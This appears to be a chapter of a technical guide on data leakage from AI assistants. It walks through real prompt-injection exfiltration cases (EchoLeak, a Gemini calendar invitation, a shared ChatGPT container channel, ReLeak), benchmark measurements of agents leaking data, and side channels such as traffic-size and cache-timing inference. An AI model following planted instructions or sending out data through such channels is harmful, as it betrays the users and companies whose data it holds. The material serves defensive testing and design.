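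Here $E$ means that the text enters, $F$ that the model follows it, $R$ that the assistant reaches the protected content, and $O$ that the content gets out to the attacker. If any factor is zero, so is the product. Each factor is conditional on the ones before it, so an engineer can't measure four safeguards separately and multiply their failure rates. For example, a filter that stops 99% of careless leaks may stop far fewer of the leaks an attacker has designed to get past it.

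A factor is zero only when every route through that link is closed. If the company removes the sending tool but the assistant can still display images from outside addresses, $O$ remains possible. Ordinary software can close routes through the entry, reach and output links. These three links correspond to Willison's "lethal trifecta" of untrusted content, private data and external communication.

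### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant built into Microsoft's office software. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that a single email from outside an organization could make Copilot leak internal data. They named the flaw EchoLeak, and it is listed in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities as CVE-2025-32711. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack from Aim's report.

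The attacker needed only an employee's email address, not an account or access to Copilot. When the employee later asked Copilot an ordinary work question, Copilot retrieved the attacker's email along with internal material. The model followed the instructions in the email and picked out sensitive details from what it could read, including the employee's messages and files.

Copilot could not send email by itself, so the attack used an image in Copilot's answer to send out the stolen details. The image's web address included the details, and the employee's software sent them to the attacker's server when it automatically requested the image. The employee saw at most what looked like a broken image, in an answer that did not mention the email.

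Researchers call this a "zero-click" attack because the employee doesn't have to open the email or click on anything. But the attack only works if the employee asks Copilot something that makes it retrieve the email.

Microsoft already had safeguards on two of the four links. A classifier checked incoming text for injections, a filter removed external hyperlinks from answers, and a browser policy limited where images could load from. The attack got past all three because each covered its link incompletely. Any one of them would have stopped the automatic leak if its coverage had been complete.

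Aim reported the flaw privately to Microsoft, which began repairs in the spring of 2025 and completed a server-side fix in May that required no action from customers. The details became public on 11 June. According to Reddy and Gujral, the changes reportedly included options to keep outside communications away from Copilot in some contexts, which blocks the attack at its entry point.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a study of how separate weaknesses in agents combine, notes that Microsoft reported no known exploitation of EchoLeak against customers. Reddy and Gujral describe EchoLeak as the first known case of a prompt injection "weaponized" to take data from a production system. "Weaponized" is a little strong for an attack that only researchers are known to have carried out. But customers would have had trouble noticing an attack, so Microsoft's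 statement depends mainly on what the company itself could detect.

### The Gemini calendar invitation

In January 2026, The Hacker News reported an attack on Google's assistant Gemini that needed no outside server. Miggo Security, which discovered it, sent the target a calendar invitation with instructions in the event's description. The instructions had no effect until the target asked Gemini an innocent question about their schedule. Gemini then read the day's events, including the invitation, and followed the instructions.

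The protected content was the user's other meetings. Gemini wrote a summary of the private meetings into the description of a new calendar event, then gave the user a harmless reply. In many company calendars, the attacker could see the new event and read the summary.

Each step used a normal calendar function. People accept invitations from strangers, assistants read event descriptions, and colleagues share calendars. A company that monitored only email and web traffic would probably have missed the leak, because the data stayed within Google Calendar and moved into an event the attacker could read.

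Google fixed the problem after Miggo reported it. The Hacker News does not say which step of the attack the fix blocked, and it describes a demonstration without mentioning any real victims.

### The shared service behind ChatGPT

On 8 September 2026, the security company Check Point's research arm published a way to pass data between ChatGPT accounts. When a task requires running code, ChatGPT starts a container, an isolated environment for that session. The containers had no direct internet access, and those of different accounts could not communicate with each other. But code often needs extra software packages, so OpenAI let all the containers use the same internal service to get them.

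That service let containers attach short notes to the items it stored. According to TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages*, one account's container could write a note that another account's container could read. The isolation between containers was intact, but both could write to the same service.

To exploit this, an attacker first had to get an instruction into the victim's session. eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim's AI Session* (2026) lists three ways: the victim could paste a malicious prompt, open a shared conversation that contained it, or use a custom version of ChatGPT with the instruction in its configuration. An attacker therefore could not pick an arbitrary account and read its email, as IlSoftware.it's *ChatGPT, un canale nascosto permetteva di sottrarre dati tra account* points out.

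After that, the victim only had to send an ordinary message. ChatGPT answered it and, in the same turn, retrieved a command the attacker had left in the shared service, carried it out, and saved the result there. In Check Point's demonstration, the result was email from the victim's connected Gmail account. The attacker could have reached other connected services the same way. The channel worked in both directions, so the attacker could plant one general instruction and decide later what to ask for.

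The victim's only sign of the attack was a small label, shown with the answer, indicating that ChatGPT had used Gmail. According to Mynavi News' *ChatGPTを悪用して他人のGmailを秘密裏に閲覧、OpenAIが対策を実施* (2026), the label appeared only after ChatGPT had read the email. eSecurity Planet mentions a stricter setting that asks for approval before a connected app acts. This request comes early enough for the user to stop the attack, if they understand why it has appeared.

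OpenAI confirmed that it had shut down the internal service involved, which closed the channel. The published accounts describe Check Point's own test and name no real victims.

| | EchoLeak | Gemini calendar | ChatGPT containers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | Email from outside | Calendar invitation | Pasted prompt, shared conversation or custom GPT |
| Data reached | The employee's email and files | Private meetings | Email in a connected Gmail account |
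| Channel | Image address, requested automatically | New calendar event visible to the attacker | Notes in a shared internal service |
| Fix | Changes on Microsoft's servers, May 2025 | Fixed after disclosure, details not given | OpenAI shut down the service |
| Known victims | None | None reported | None reported |

### After a channel closes

Fixing one channel leaves the rest of the chain in place, and an attacker can look for another way to get data out. Copilot is the clearest example. In December 2026, the team that found EchoLeak, by then working at Cato Networks, reported three new zero-click attacks on Copilot. Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* describes the attacks, which the researchers named ReLeak. Each began with an email, as EchoLeak had, and used the employee's own permissions to reach data.

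The three attacks differed only in how they sent the data out. In one, Microsoft's search engine Bing fetched an image address that contained the data. In another, Copilot created a document containing such an address, and Microsoft's background software requested it. The third sent the data from the environment where Copilot runs code. Microsoft patched one of the flaws in September and the other two in November. Cato said it knew of no affected customers.

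A little over five months before the shared service became public, Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) described a separate hidden path to the public internet from the same kind of ChatGPT code environment.

An engineer listing a new assistant's disclosure channels should therefore start with everything the assistant can cause to be written or requested, including by other software that processes its output. Praetorian, a security company quoted by The Hacker News, makes this point about every field, log, database entry and file that a model can write to. The list will be long, and nobody can be certain it is complete.

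### Which data the model will hand over

The cases show that the whole chain can work in real products. Researchers measure how often it works, and for which data, by running many attempts under controlled conditions. AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark, simulates surroundings such as a bank or an office, gives an agent a user's task, and places an attacker's instruction in something the agent will read. It has 97 user tasks and 629 security tests.

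AgentDojo originally tested only the theft of data held in tools that the attacker already controlled. *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (Alizadeh, Samei and colleagues, 2025) extended the banking part to cover anything the agent saw while doing its job. It combined 16 user tasks with four versions of an injected instruction, in simple and already well-known wording, to email personal data to an outsider. The models, which included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 4, are now old, so the results do not describe current products.

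| Data the instruction asked for | What happened |
|---|---|
| Balance and address | The most effective version overall. It succeeded 93% of the time against Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 55% against Llama 4 |
| Password alone | No success against any model except Llama 4 |
| Password and balance | More successful than the password alone against most models, but only GPT-3.5 and Llama 4 gave up the password itself |
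| Password, balance and address | Every model except GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 gave up the password at least some of the time |

The models had learned to protect passwords, probably through safety training, as Alizadeh and colleagues suggest, but they had not learned to ignore injected instructions. In response to the mixed request, they typically withheld the password and supplied the balance. The second link in the chain had already failed, and the damage was limited because the models tended not to disclose passwords.

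The models' tendency to withhold passwords is a poor safeguard for a company. Nobody trained them to treat the company's price list or a customer's discount like a password, and both look like ordinary business text. The tendency also weakened when the instruction asked for the password along with other details.

An attempt counted as a success if any personal data leaked, so the rates for the mixed requests mostly reflect leaks of balances and addresses. When Alizadeh and colleagues counted only passwords in the version that requested a password and one other detail, GPT-3.5's rate was 18.75%, or 3 of the 16 tasks. With so few tasks, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 4% to 46%. GPT-3.5 leaked no passwords in the version with two other details, which runs against the general trend and may be due to chance.

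An overall attack success rate doesn't show how much results vary by type of data. Most models had an overall rate of around 20%, but the same model could be near 93% for one type and at zero for another. A company testing its own assistant should plant the data it needs to protect and report the results for each type separately.

The attacks' success also depended on the user's task. In a larger set of 48 tasks, the average success rate was about 15%, and it was highest when the task itself involved extracting data or authorizing something. This makes sense because an agent that is already gathering personal details and passing them on only has to change the recipient. Besides leaking data, the attacks reduced the share of user tasks that most models completed correctly by 15 to 50 percentage points. Some defenses in AgentDojo cut the attack success rate to zero on the 16 tasks, but none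 prevented every leak on the 48.

### Leaks that leave the answer unchanged

A tester who reads only the assistant's answers would have missed all three attacks on real products. Lan and colleagues at eBay measured how much such a tester can miss. They built an agent on a small open model, Qwen2.5 7B, and gave it a tool for making web requests. The user always asked the agent to summarize a web page. The researchers controlled the page and put an instruction in the parts that the agent previewed automatically. They also ran the server that would receive stolen data, so they could count leaks from the network traffic instead of from the agent's text.

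The agent leaked data in about 89% of 480 runs. Safety checks on the final answer missed 95% of the successful attacks, so in about 85% of all runs the agent leaked data without the checks detecting it. The user meanwhile received a normal summary.

The researchers made the attack easy by putting the secret directly in the context window, giving the agent almost no system prompt, and letting it contact any address. Three links in the chain were therefore open by design, and the experiment measured how often a small model would follow the instruction. A stronger model with a better-defended system would presumably leak less often. The 95% figure applies more generally because a check on the answer cannot detect a request that the agent made before writing it.

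The experiment also shows how testers can undercount leaks in network logs. When the agent sent the secret in several pieces, measured leakage in any single request fell by 73%, and simple data loss prevention rules missed the leak. Testers should therefore combine everything an agent sent during a run before checking for the secret.

Even complete logs of the user's computer may not show the disclosure. ShadowLeak, which the security company Radware demonstrated in 2025, used an email to make ChatGPT's Deep Research agent find data in a Gmail inbox and send it out through a web address. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* notes that the web request came from OpenAI's side, so it might never appear in the user's browser or their employer's monitoring. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025, and no campaign against real victims is known. Customers of a hosted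 assistant have to ask the provider for records of what the agent requested, and should find out before an incident whether the provider keeps them.

### Scoring each failure separately

A tester cannot tell from an attack success rate alone where in the chain an attack stopped. Suppose a tester sends the Northgate email to two versions of the company assistant, 100 times each. The counts are invented.

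| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Email entered the context | 100 | 100 |
| Model followed the instruction | 40 | 2 |
| Assistant opened the price list | 40 | 2 |
| Price list reached Northgate | 0 | 2 |

Version A has an attack success rate of zero, and version B's is 2%. A protects the price list better because it cannot send messages outside the company. But if the next email tells the assistant to report a false delivery date to Priya, A is likely to comply far more often than B. Someone who chose A because of its score would get confidentiality but might wrongly believe that A protects integrity too.

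AgentSecBench, the benchmark by Alpay and Alpay, keeps these scores separate with three tests, which they call games. In the instruction-integrity game, a document contains an instruction unrelated to the summary the user asked for, and the model fails if it follows that instruction. In the retrieval-confidentiality game, the context contains another customer's secret, and the model fails if the secret appears in its output. In the capability-integrity game, text returned by a tool names an action that the user's policy does not allow, and the model fails if it selects that action.

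For each run, the benchmark also records whether the forbidden item was still visible to the model after the defense had done its work. A defense that wraps text in warnings leaves the item visible and relies on the model's restraint. A defense that deletes the other customer's record before the model runs takes the item away. Alpay and Alpay split the risk accordingly:

$$R = q\,p_{\text{open}} + (1 - q)\,p_{\text{closed}}$$

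Here $q$ is the probability that the defense leaves the item visible, $p_{\text{open}}$ is the failure rate when it is visible, and $p_{\text{closed}}$ is the failure rate when it is not. For a secret, $p_{\text{closed}}$ should be tiny, because the model would have to guess the secret.

Two defenses with the same measured risk can leave very different risks under a new attack. Suppose a warning label leaves every secret visible, so $q = 1$, and the model discloses 1% of them. A record filter lets through one secret in fifty, so $q = 0.02$, and the model, with no warning, discloses half of those. Both give a risk of 1%. If an attacker then finds wording that makes the model disclose any secret it can see, the risk rises to 100% with the label but only to 2% with the filter, because the filter selects records by whose they are, which the attacker's wording doesn't affect.

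For actions, a further check can reject a forbidden call after the model proposes it. If that check misses at most a fraction $r$ of forbidden proposals, the risk that a forbidden action is carried out is at most $rR$. This $r$ has to hold for the proposals an attacker would provoke, which may be harder to recognize than those in a test set.

All three scores rely on exact markers, so they miss any secret that the model has paraphrased.

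### Repeated attempts

Attack success rates usually refer to one attempt, and an attacker can make many. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and the attempts are independent, all $k$ of them fail with probability $(1-p)^k$. The chance of at least one success is therefore

$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
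| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 10% | 65% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

If a model resists 99% of attempts, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts succeeds at least once about 63% of the time. The attempts can go to different people. For example, a Northgate employee who wants the price list could write once to each of 100 people in the sales department, and needs only one of their assistants to comply.

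To keep the chance of any successful attack below 5% over 1,000 attempts, the success rate per attempt must be below about 0.005%, or one in 19,500. A tester who wanted 95% confidence that a model met this standard would need around 58,000 independent runs without a successful attack. Few companies will do this for every new version of an assistant, which is a practical reason to block at least one link with software that behaves the same way on every run.

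The formula assumes that attempts are independent, but real attempts are often related. Suppose an attack always works in 1% of test scenarios and never in the others, so the test reports a 1% success rate. Repeating the attack 100 times in one randomly chosen scenario still succeeds only 1% of the time. If the attack instead works 2% of the time in half the scenarios and never in the rest, the average is again 1%, but 100 attempts in one randomly chosen scenario succeed at least once about 43% of the time. When the success rate differs between scenarios and the attacker keeps repeating the same attack in one of them, using the average rate in the formula overstates the danger.

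Defenders can also interrupt a series of attempts. If the company blocks a sender after three suspicious emails, the attacker doesn't get 100 attempts from that address. This helps only if the failed attempts are visible, and an assistant that ignores an injection without reporting it may leave no sign of the attempt.

### Adaptive attackers

Learning pushes the other way. An attacker who sees what failed can change the next attempt, so the success rate rises as the series goes on. The formula then becomes

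$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{k} (1 - p_i)$$

where $p_i$ is the chance that attempt $i$ succeeds after all the earlier ones have failed. If the rate stays at 1%, ten attempts give a 9.6% chance of success. If it starts at 1% and rises by one percentage point each time, they give about 43%.

A test with a fixed list of attacks leaves out this learning. It also measures a different quantity from the one an attacker cares about. If $p(x)$ is the success rate of attack text $x$, a test that averages over $m$ texts reports the left-hand side of

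$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} p(x_i) \;\le\; \max_{i}\, p(x_i) \;\le\; \max_{x}\, p(x)$$

The right-hand side is the success rate of the best text anyone could write, which is the text an attacker wants to find. If 49 texts on a list of 50 never work and the remaining one works half the time, the average success rate is 1%, but an attacker who finds that one can use it every time. AgentDojo includes an option that takes the most effective of its four stock attacks, which corresponds to the middle term, but this doesn't measure how well a fifth attack would work.

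The gap can be very large. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's rewritten emails succeeded in nearly every scenario, although the originals had almost always failed. A developer may also have trained a model on published attacks, which would lower its score on the fixed list but might do little against new ones. Searching for new attacks has also become easier. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the ReLeak researchers used AI agents to write and test the malicious prompts.

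A tester can partly make up for this by letting a human or automated attacker make a stated number of attempts against the defended system, and reporting how the success rate grows as more attempts are allowed. The result is still a lower bound, because someone with more time or a better idea may do better. A fixed list of attacks remains useful for checking whether an update has made an assistant worse, since the attacks are the same each time.

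The injection rates that developers publish in system cards, the documents that describe a model's tests at release, need the same scrutiny. A success rate for single attempts is not comparable with a rate for at least one success in 100 attempts, nor are results from a fixed list of attacks comparable with results from attackers who could adapt. The rates also depend on whether the test covered the model alone or the product with its filters, and on whether success meant that the model followed an instruction or that data got out. Even a rate of zero should be reported with its sample size, because with no successes in 100 independent attempts, the true rate could still be as high as 3% at 95% confidence. At that rate, an attacker who made another 100 attempts would succeed at least once about 95% of the time.

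## Finding the ways content leaks without injection

Priya saw three salaries when she asked about staff costs, even though nobody had attacked the assistant. A list of known attacks won't help an engineer find leaks like this one. The engineer has to start from the protected content and work out everywhere it can go.

### Listing content and channels

For each kind of protected content, the engineer writes down who may receive it and what they may use it for. The content's owner usually has to supply these rules. The engineer then lists the assistant's output channels and everyone who can read each one, which is often more people than its designers expected. For example, a log that two engineers use every day may also be readable by a hosting company's support staff.

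The table does this for part of the company assistant. Messages go to Northgate's buyers, search queries go to an outside search engine, and only the developer's engineers can read the log. "Yes" means the rules allow the content to pass through that channel.

| Protected content | Permitted readers and uses | Answer to Priya | Message to Northgate | Web search query | Log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
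| Salary spreadsheet | Human resources staff, to run payroll | No | No | No | No |
| Internal price list | Sales staff, to prepare offers | Yes | No | No | No |
| Northgate's discount | Sales staff and Northgate's buyers, to agree orders | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Merger emails | Directors, without the assistant's help | No | No | No | No |
| System prompt | The developer's engineers, to maintain the assistant | No | No | No | Yes |

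If $A(c)$ is the allow-set of permitted recipients for content $c$, as in *PrivacyFlow*, and $R(h)$ is the set of people who can read channel $h$, then the pairing respects the rule about readers only if

$$R(h) \subseteq A(c)$$

One unauthorized reader is enough to break this condition. The engineer has to check permitted uses separately.

The rules forbid 16 of the 20 pairings, and the engineer looks for the control that should prevent each one. Folder permissions should keep salaries out of Priya's answers if the search applies her permissions. There may be no control keeping the price list out of a web search query if the model writes the query from whatever is in its context window. A forbidden pairing with no control is worth fixing even if nobody has seen it leak. To test an existing control, the engineer can plant a dummy record with an invented name, ask an ordinary question that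 should bring up the record, and look for the name in every channel.

The table needs updating whenever somebody connects a new tool or gives more people access to a log.

### Labelled emails in Copilot

Companies using Microsoft 365 can label an email "Confidential" and write a data loss prevention (DLP) rule that stops Copilot from processing anything with that label. Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) shows how this should work. Its author sent a labelled message about an invented "Project Bunny" and asked Copilot Chat about the project. Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but could not disclose the content.

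By the time of that test, Microsoft had fixed a fault in the rule. In early 2026, Copilot Chat was summarising labelled emails in the Sent Items and Drafts folders for customers whose DLP rules prohibited it. In advisory CW1226324, Microsoft attributed the fault to a "code issue". Other folders seemed unaffected.

Office365ITPros dates the first customer reports to 21 January. Microsoft issued the advisory on 3 February and began deploying a fix within three hours of logging the fault, according to The Stack's *28 days later Copilot is probably not ingesting confidential email anymore*. Microsoft was still monitoring the rollout on 19 February, so some customers may have been exposed for about four weeks. The fault could also be older than the reports, because The Stack found it unclear whether 21 January was the date of the first complaints or of an update that broke the rule.

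The first alert described the fault only as Copilot Chat "improperly summarizing email messages". The Stack suggests that this mild wording helped keep the fault from being more widely noticed for two weeks. An administrator reading it could easily have thought the summaries were poor and not realized that a security rule had failed.

Microsoft said that the user had written the emails and that the fault "did not provide anyone access to information they weren't already authorized to see". It said its access controls and data protection policies "remained intact", but accepted that Copilot should have excluded the emails. By this account, no new person read anything, and the only disclosure was a use that the label prohibited. It is hard to reconcile intact policies with a DLP rule that Copilot did not apply, unless Microsoft meant only that the policies were still in place. The Stack asked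 whether sensitive information had crossed boundaries inside customers' organizations, and Microsoft did not answer.

An engineer who tested the rule with one labelled email in the inbox would have seen it work. Office365ITPros points out that Sent Items was an easy place to check, since confidential messages routinely end up there. Engineers should therefore list every place where content is stored, including sent mail, drafts, archives and attachments, and put a dummy item in each.

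### ChatGPT's cache fault of March 2023

A system can retrieve the right content and then deliver it to the wrong person. In March 2023, ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations, and OpenAI took the service offline. OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage* traces the fault to software separate from the language model.

ChatGPT's servers kept user information in a cache, a fast temporary store, to avoid querying the main database for every request. The servers shared a pool of open connections to the cache. Each request borrowed a connection, sent its query, took the next reply from the queue, and returned the connection to the pool.

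Suppose a server asks the cache for Ana's account details, but something cancels her request before the server collects the reply. The connection goes back to the pool with Ana's details still in the queue. When Ben's request borrows the same connection, it takes the next reply, which is Ana's. Usually the reply is the wrong type of data, and Ben gets an error message. If it is the right type, the server accepts it and shows Ana's details to Ben.

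The bug was in redis-py, an open-source library. At 1 a.m. Pacific time on 20 March, OpenAI made a server change that caused a spike in cancelled requests, which made mix-ups more likely.

The fault may also have exposed payment details for 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active during a nine-hour window. These included names, email and payment addresses, and the type, last four digits and expiry date of credit cards. OpenAI believed that far fewer people's details had actually reached someone else, because a subscriber would have had to open a misdirected confirmation email or visit a particular account page during the window.

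OpenAI patched the library and added a check that cached data belongs to the user who requested it. The servers had previously accepted any reply of the expected type. An engineer testing a new assistant for this kind of fault needs at least two accounts with different dummy data, because a single account on a quiet system has no other user's data to receive. The engineer should cancel many requests while both accounts are busy.

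### Shared conversations in search results

Most chatbots have a share button that copies a conversation to its own web address. Anyone with the address can open the copy. The copy's only protection is that the address is too hard to guess, so posting the link in public exposes the conversation.

In late July 2026, Reddit users found that a Google search returned a long list of shared Claude conversations. Some reportedly included cryptocurrency wallet keys, names and addresses, according to *A trove of users' seemingly private conversations with Anthropic's Claude AI chatbot* (Nolan, 2026). The search also returned artifacts, documents and small apps made with Claude. On 27 July, the Monday after the discovery, Axios could still find artifacts on Google but no conversations (*Users' Claude creations are showing up in Google search*, 2026). The artifacts included business plans and planning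 documents for a clinical trial, though Axios could not immediately verify who had made them or whether they were genuine.

Anthropic said it does not give search engines directories of shared chats, and that the links are "not guessable or discoverable unless people choose to share them themselves". It added that a link appears in search results only after somebody posts it where a search engine can see it, such as a forum. Google's spokesperson replied that search engines do not decide which pages are public and that website owners control how Google handles their pages.

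Both statements can be true, and the settings on Anthropic's website explain much of the rest. A website can use a file called robots.txt to list pages that search engines' crawlers should not open. It can also send a "noindex" instruction with a page that search engines should not list, but a crawler has to open the page to read that instruction. Search Engine Journal's *Indexed Claude Chats Show Why Disallow Is Not Noindex* found on 27 July that Claude's shared conversations had both. Because robots.txt kept Google's crawler out, Google could not read the noindex instruction and could still list an address that it found on another website.

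WIRED reported that the pages had no noindex tag, according to IBTimes UK's *Claude AI-Shared Erotic Role-Play and Legal Advice Surfaced on Google*. Anthropic may have added the instruction after WIRED looked, or WIRED may have checked the page's text and missed the header sent with it. Search Engine Journal could not establish what the site had sent earlier. The result would have been similar in either case, because robots.txt had blocked crawlers from these pages since at least September 2025, which would have kept them from reading a noindex instruction. That month, Anthropic told Forbes that it relied on robots.txt, and Forbes noted that this does not guarantee that a page stays out of search results.

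Removing a page from search results does not make it private. Nolan found many of the exposed links still worked for anyone who had them. Users can withdraw a shared conversation in Claude's settings, but they have to separately unpublish any artifact made in it.

ChatGPT had a similar problem in the summer of 2025, with a different cause. OpenAI had let users make a shared conversation discoverable by search engines. Search Engine Land's *ChatGPT kills Google-indexable chats over privacy fears* explains that users had to choose the conversation and tick a box. Fast Company then found thousands of conversations in Google's results, and Nolan, citing Forbes, puts the total at almost 100,000. OpenAI at first called the labelling "sufficiently clear" but soon removed the option. In *OpenAI will no longer let ChatGPT conversations be discoverable on Google*, Morris (2025) quotes OpenAI's chief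 information security officer, Dane Stuckey, who called it a "short-lived experiment" that gave people too many opportunities to share things by accident.

The ChatGPT feature worked as its checkbox described, so the problem was that people misunderstood it. Some may have wanted only to send a link to a friend. Claude's users had asked for a link, but those who sent it to one person may not have known that search engines could find it if the recipient posted it. Fortune (2025) reported that links from xAI's chatbot Grok were published automatically on Grok's website and left open to search engines.

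In the inventory, the readers of a share link are everyone on the internet, no matter who the user meant to send it to, so the condition $R(h) \subseteq A(c)$ fails for all five kinds of content in the table. If Priya shares a conversation that quotes Northgate's discount, Northgate's competitors could read it, even if she sends the link only to Northgate.

### By-products of an answer

An assistant producing an answer also generates search queries, tool calls, logs and other text that the user may never see. Each of these needs its own column in the inventory because it usually has different readers from the answer.

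Search queries are one kind of tool-call argument, a value that a system passes to a tool. Google Search Console shows website owners which searches led Google to display their sites. In 2025, the consultant Jason Packer noticed about 200 entries there that looked like whole prompts typed into ChatGPT, some very personal. heise online's *ChatGPT prompts apparently appeared in Google Search Console* reports that each of these entries began with a ChatGPT web address. Packer and another consultant, Slobodan Manić, found a faulty input box that apparently made ChatGPT search the web for every prompt and added that address to the start of the prompt.

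Packer thinks, though he is not certain, that the layer of ChatGPT that should reduce a prompt to a few search terms sent the entire prompt instead. The text would then have reached Google and the owners of any websites Google considered relevant. OpenAI did not confirm this. It said it had fixed an error that temporarily affected how a small number of search queries were sent.

The company assistant could leak in the same way without a bug. If Priya asks whether Northgate's 18% discount is normal for the industry, the model should search for typical discounts in that industry. If it includes Northgate's name and the figure in the query, it discloses both to the search company. Priya sees only a sensible answer, so the engineer has to read the queries to find the leak.

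Logs hold copies of almost everything else, often after the conversation ends. In August 2026, Cybernews researchers found 17.6 million files belonging to 302.ai, a service that lets customers use many companies' models through one account. The files were in cloud storage that anybody could open without a password. TechRadar's *Security breach at AI aggregator exposes over 18 million files* reports that they included more than 144,000 chat logs with prompts, answers, timestamps and personal details. The operator closed the storage about a month later. Nobody outside the company knows how long it had been open or whether others had copied the files.

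Some of those logs came from a manufacturer's customer-support chatbot. The manufacturer's customers had probably never heard of 302.ai, even though it held their conversations. An inventory of only the company's own servers would miss these copies, so the engineer should ask every supplier that handles a prompt what it stores and who can read it.

Three other by-products are easy to overlook:

- **Reasoning text.** Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer. The company assistant might consider a colleague's salary in these steps and leave it out of the answer, but the salary still leaks if the product displays the steps to Priya or saves them in a log that others can read. A test has to score the reasoning separately from the answer.
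- **Error messages.** If the file search fails, the program may return the full path of the file it tried to open. A folder called "Site closure 2027" would tell Priya something important even though she cannot open it. Detailed errors can go to a restricted log, with only a short notice for the user.
- **Prompts inside client software.** If a phone app or web page assembles the prompt on the user's device, anyone with a copy of the software can extract the system prompt without asking the model anything. Telling the model to keep the prompt secret has no effect on this route. The developer has to assemble the prompt on a server, and should keep passwords out of it in any case.

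### Encrypted traffic

A side channel carries information that nobody meant to send. An attacker exploits one by measuring the system from outside, without needing to put any text into the victim's context window.

Encryption hides what a chatbot writes but reveals roughly how much it writes and when. McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, express the relationship as

$$\text{size}(\text{ciphertext}) = \text{size}(\text{plaintext}) + C$$

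where the ciphertext is the encrypted data and $C$ is a small constant. Most chatbots stream their answers, sending each token or small group of tokens as soon as the model produces it. Somebody watching the connection therefore sees a long series of sizes and time gaps, which varies with the text. Microsoft, where both researchers work, says that the observer could be a government with access to an internet provider, or somebody on the same Wi-Fi network.

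McDonald and Bar Or tested whether this series reveals the topic of a question. They wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal and sent each one 100 times to 28 models. They also sent 11,716 unrelated questions once each. For each model, they trained classifiers on the sizes and timings of the encrypted replies, then tested them on 20 versions of the money-laundering question that were not in the training data.

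They scored the classifiers by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 100% for a classifier that ranks every money-laundering conversation above all the others. The score was above 98% for 17 of the 28 models. It was lower for Google's Gemini models (81.9% to 84.0%) and Amazon's Nova models (71.2% to 77.5%), possibly because their providers group more tokens together before sending them.

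Mass surveillance is a harder task, because almost nobody is discussing the chosen topic. If one conversation in about 10,000 is on the topic, the share of flagged conversations that really are on it is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r}{r + 10{,}000 f}$$

where $r$ is the share of target conversations that the classifier catches and $f$ is the share of other conversations that it flags by mistake. McDonald and Bar Or project 100% precision for 17 models, with the classifier catching 5% to 20% of the target conversations.

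That projection is uncertain because the experiment used at most 11,716 unrelated questions per model. Even a classifier that flagged none of them could have a true false-alarm rate as high as about 0.026%, at 95% confidence. With $r = 0.2$, precision could then be as low as 7%, or about 13 false alarms for each correct alarm. The experiment clearly shows that the traffic reveals the topic under test conditions, but it used single questions on one topic. An observer would have to train a new classifier for each topic and model.

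An observer who suspects a particular person needs much less precision. A competitor on the same hotel Wi-Fi as a director, for example, might want to know whether the director is asking the company assistant about a merger. The observer would learn the topic but none of the text. Earlier work by Weiss and colleagues, which McDonald and Bar Or describe, went further, using token lengths to reconstruct plausible sentences from a chatbot's answers.

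iTnews' *AI providers plug metadata leak that exposed encrypted chat topics* reports no sign that anyone had used Whisper Leak against real users. OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral and xAI deployed countermeasures. McDonald and Bar Or tested three, which were adding random padding, sending tokens in larger groups and inserting extra packets. Each made the attack less effective, but none stopped it completely.

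Techniques that speed up a model can reveal more about its conversations. In speculative decoding, the system guesses several tokens ahead and keeps the guesses that the model confirms. The number of correct guesses depends on the text and affects the network traffic. Schneier's *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs* reproduces the abstract of a study in which an observer tried to identify which of 50 prompts a user had sent. When the model's randomness setting was low, accuracy ranged from 77.6% to 100% across four versions of the technique. At a higher setting, accuracy was still 24% for the least revealing version, compared with 2% for random guessing. These figures don't measure the risk for ordinary conversations, because identifying one of 50 known prompts is much easier than identifying a prompt that could be about anything.

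### Shared caches

In the 2023 fault, the cache returned one user's data to another. A cache that works correctly can also leak information through the speed of its replies. To save computing time, a provider may store the model's work on the opening of a prompt and reuse it when another prompt starts the same way. Some providers also reuse work for prompts with a similar meaning. Both kinds of reuse make the reply faster.

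Zheng and colleagues, whose work McDonald and Bar Or summarize, showed that an attacker who shares a machine with other users can infer what they have typed from response times. The attacker sends guesses and times the replies. A fast reply suggests that the guess matches a prompt already in the cache.

Guessing piece by piece can make this practical. Suppose another customer's prompt consists of a standard form followed by a four-digit code, and the cache can match one digit at a time. The attacker tries all ten values for the first digit, keeps the one with the fastest reply, and moves on to the second. This takes at most 40 guesses, compared with up to 10,000 for guessing the whole code at once. Real attacks would need repeated measurements, because network delays vary and the attacker's own guesses enter the cache. If the cache matches only longer blocks of text, the attacker has to guess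 more at a time.

An engineer should ask the provider whether different customers share a cache. If they do, the response time of every request can leak information about cached content to any customer who can send prompts to the same machine.

### Who can repair the fault

The fix depends on whether ordinary software failed or the model mishandled content it was allowed to have. An engineer can often tell which by replacing the model with a very simple program.

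One version of this program ignores its input and always returns the same sentence. If protected content still escapes, the model played no part in the leak. This test would identify the 2023 cache fault and the open storage at 302.ai as ordinary software or storage errors. Another version copies its whole context window into the answer. If a labelled email then appears on the screen, the software failed to withhold that email from the model, as in the Copilot fault. In that case, the model's behaviour affected only how much of the email appeared in the summary.

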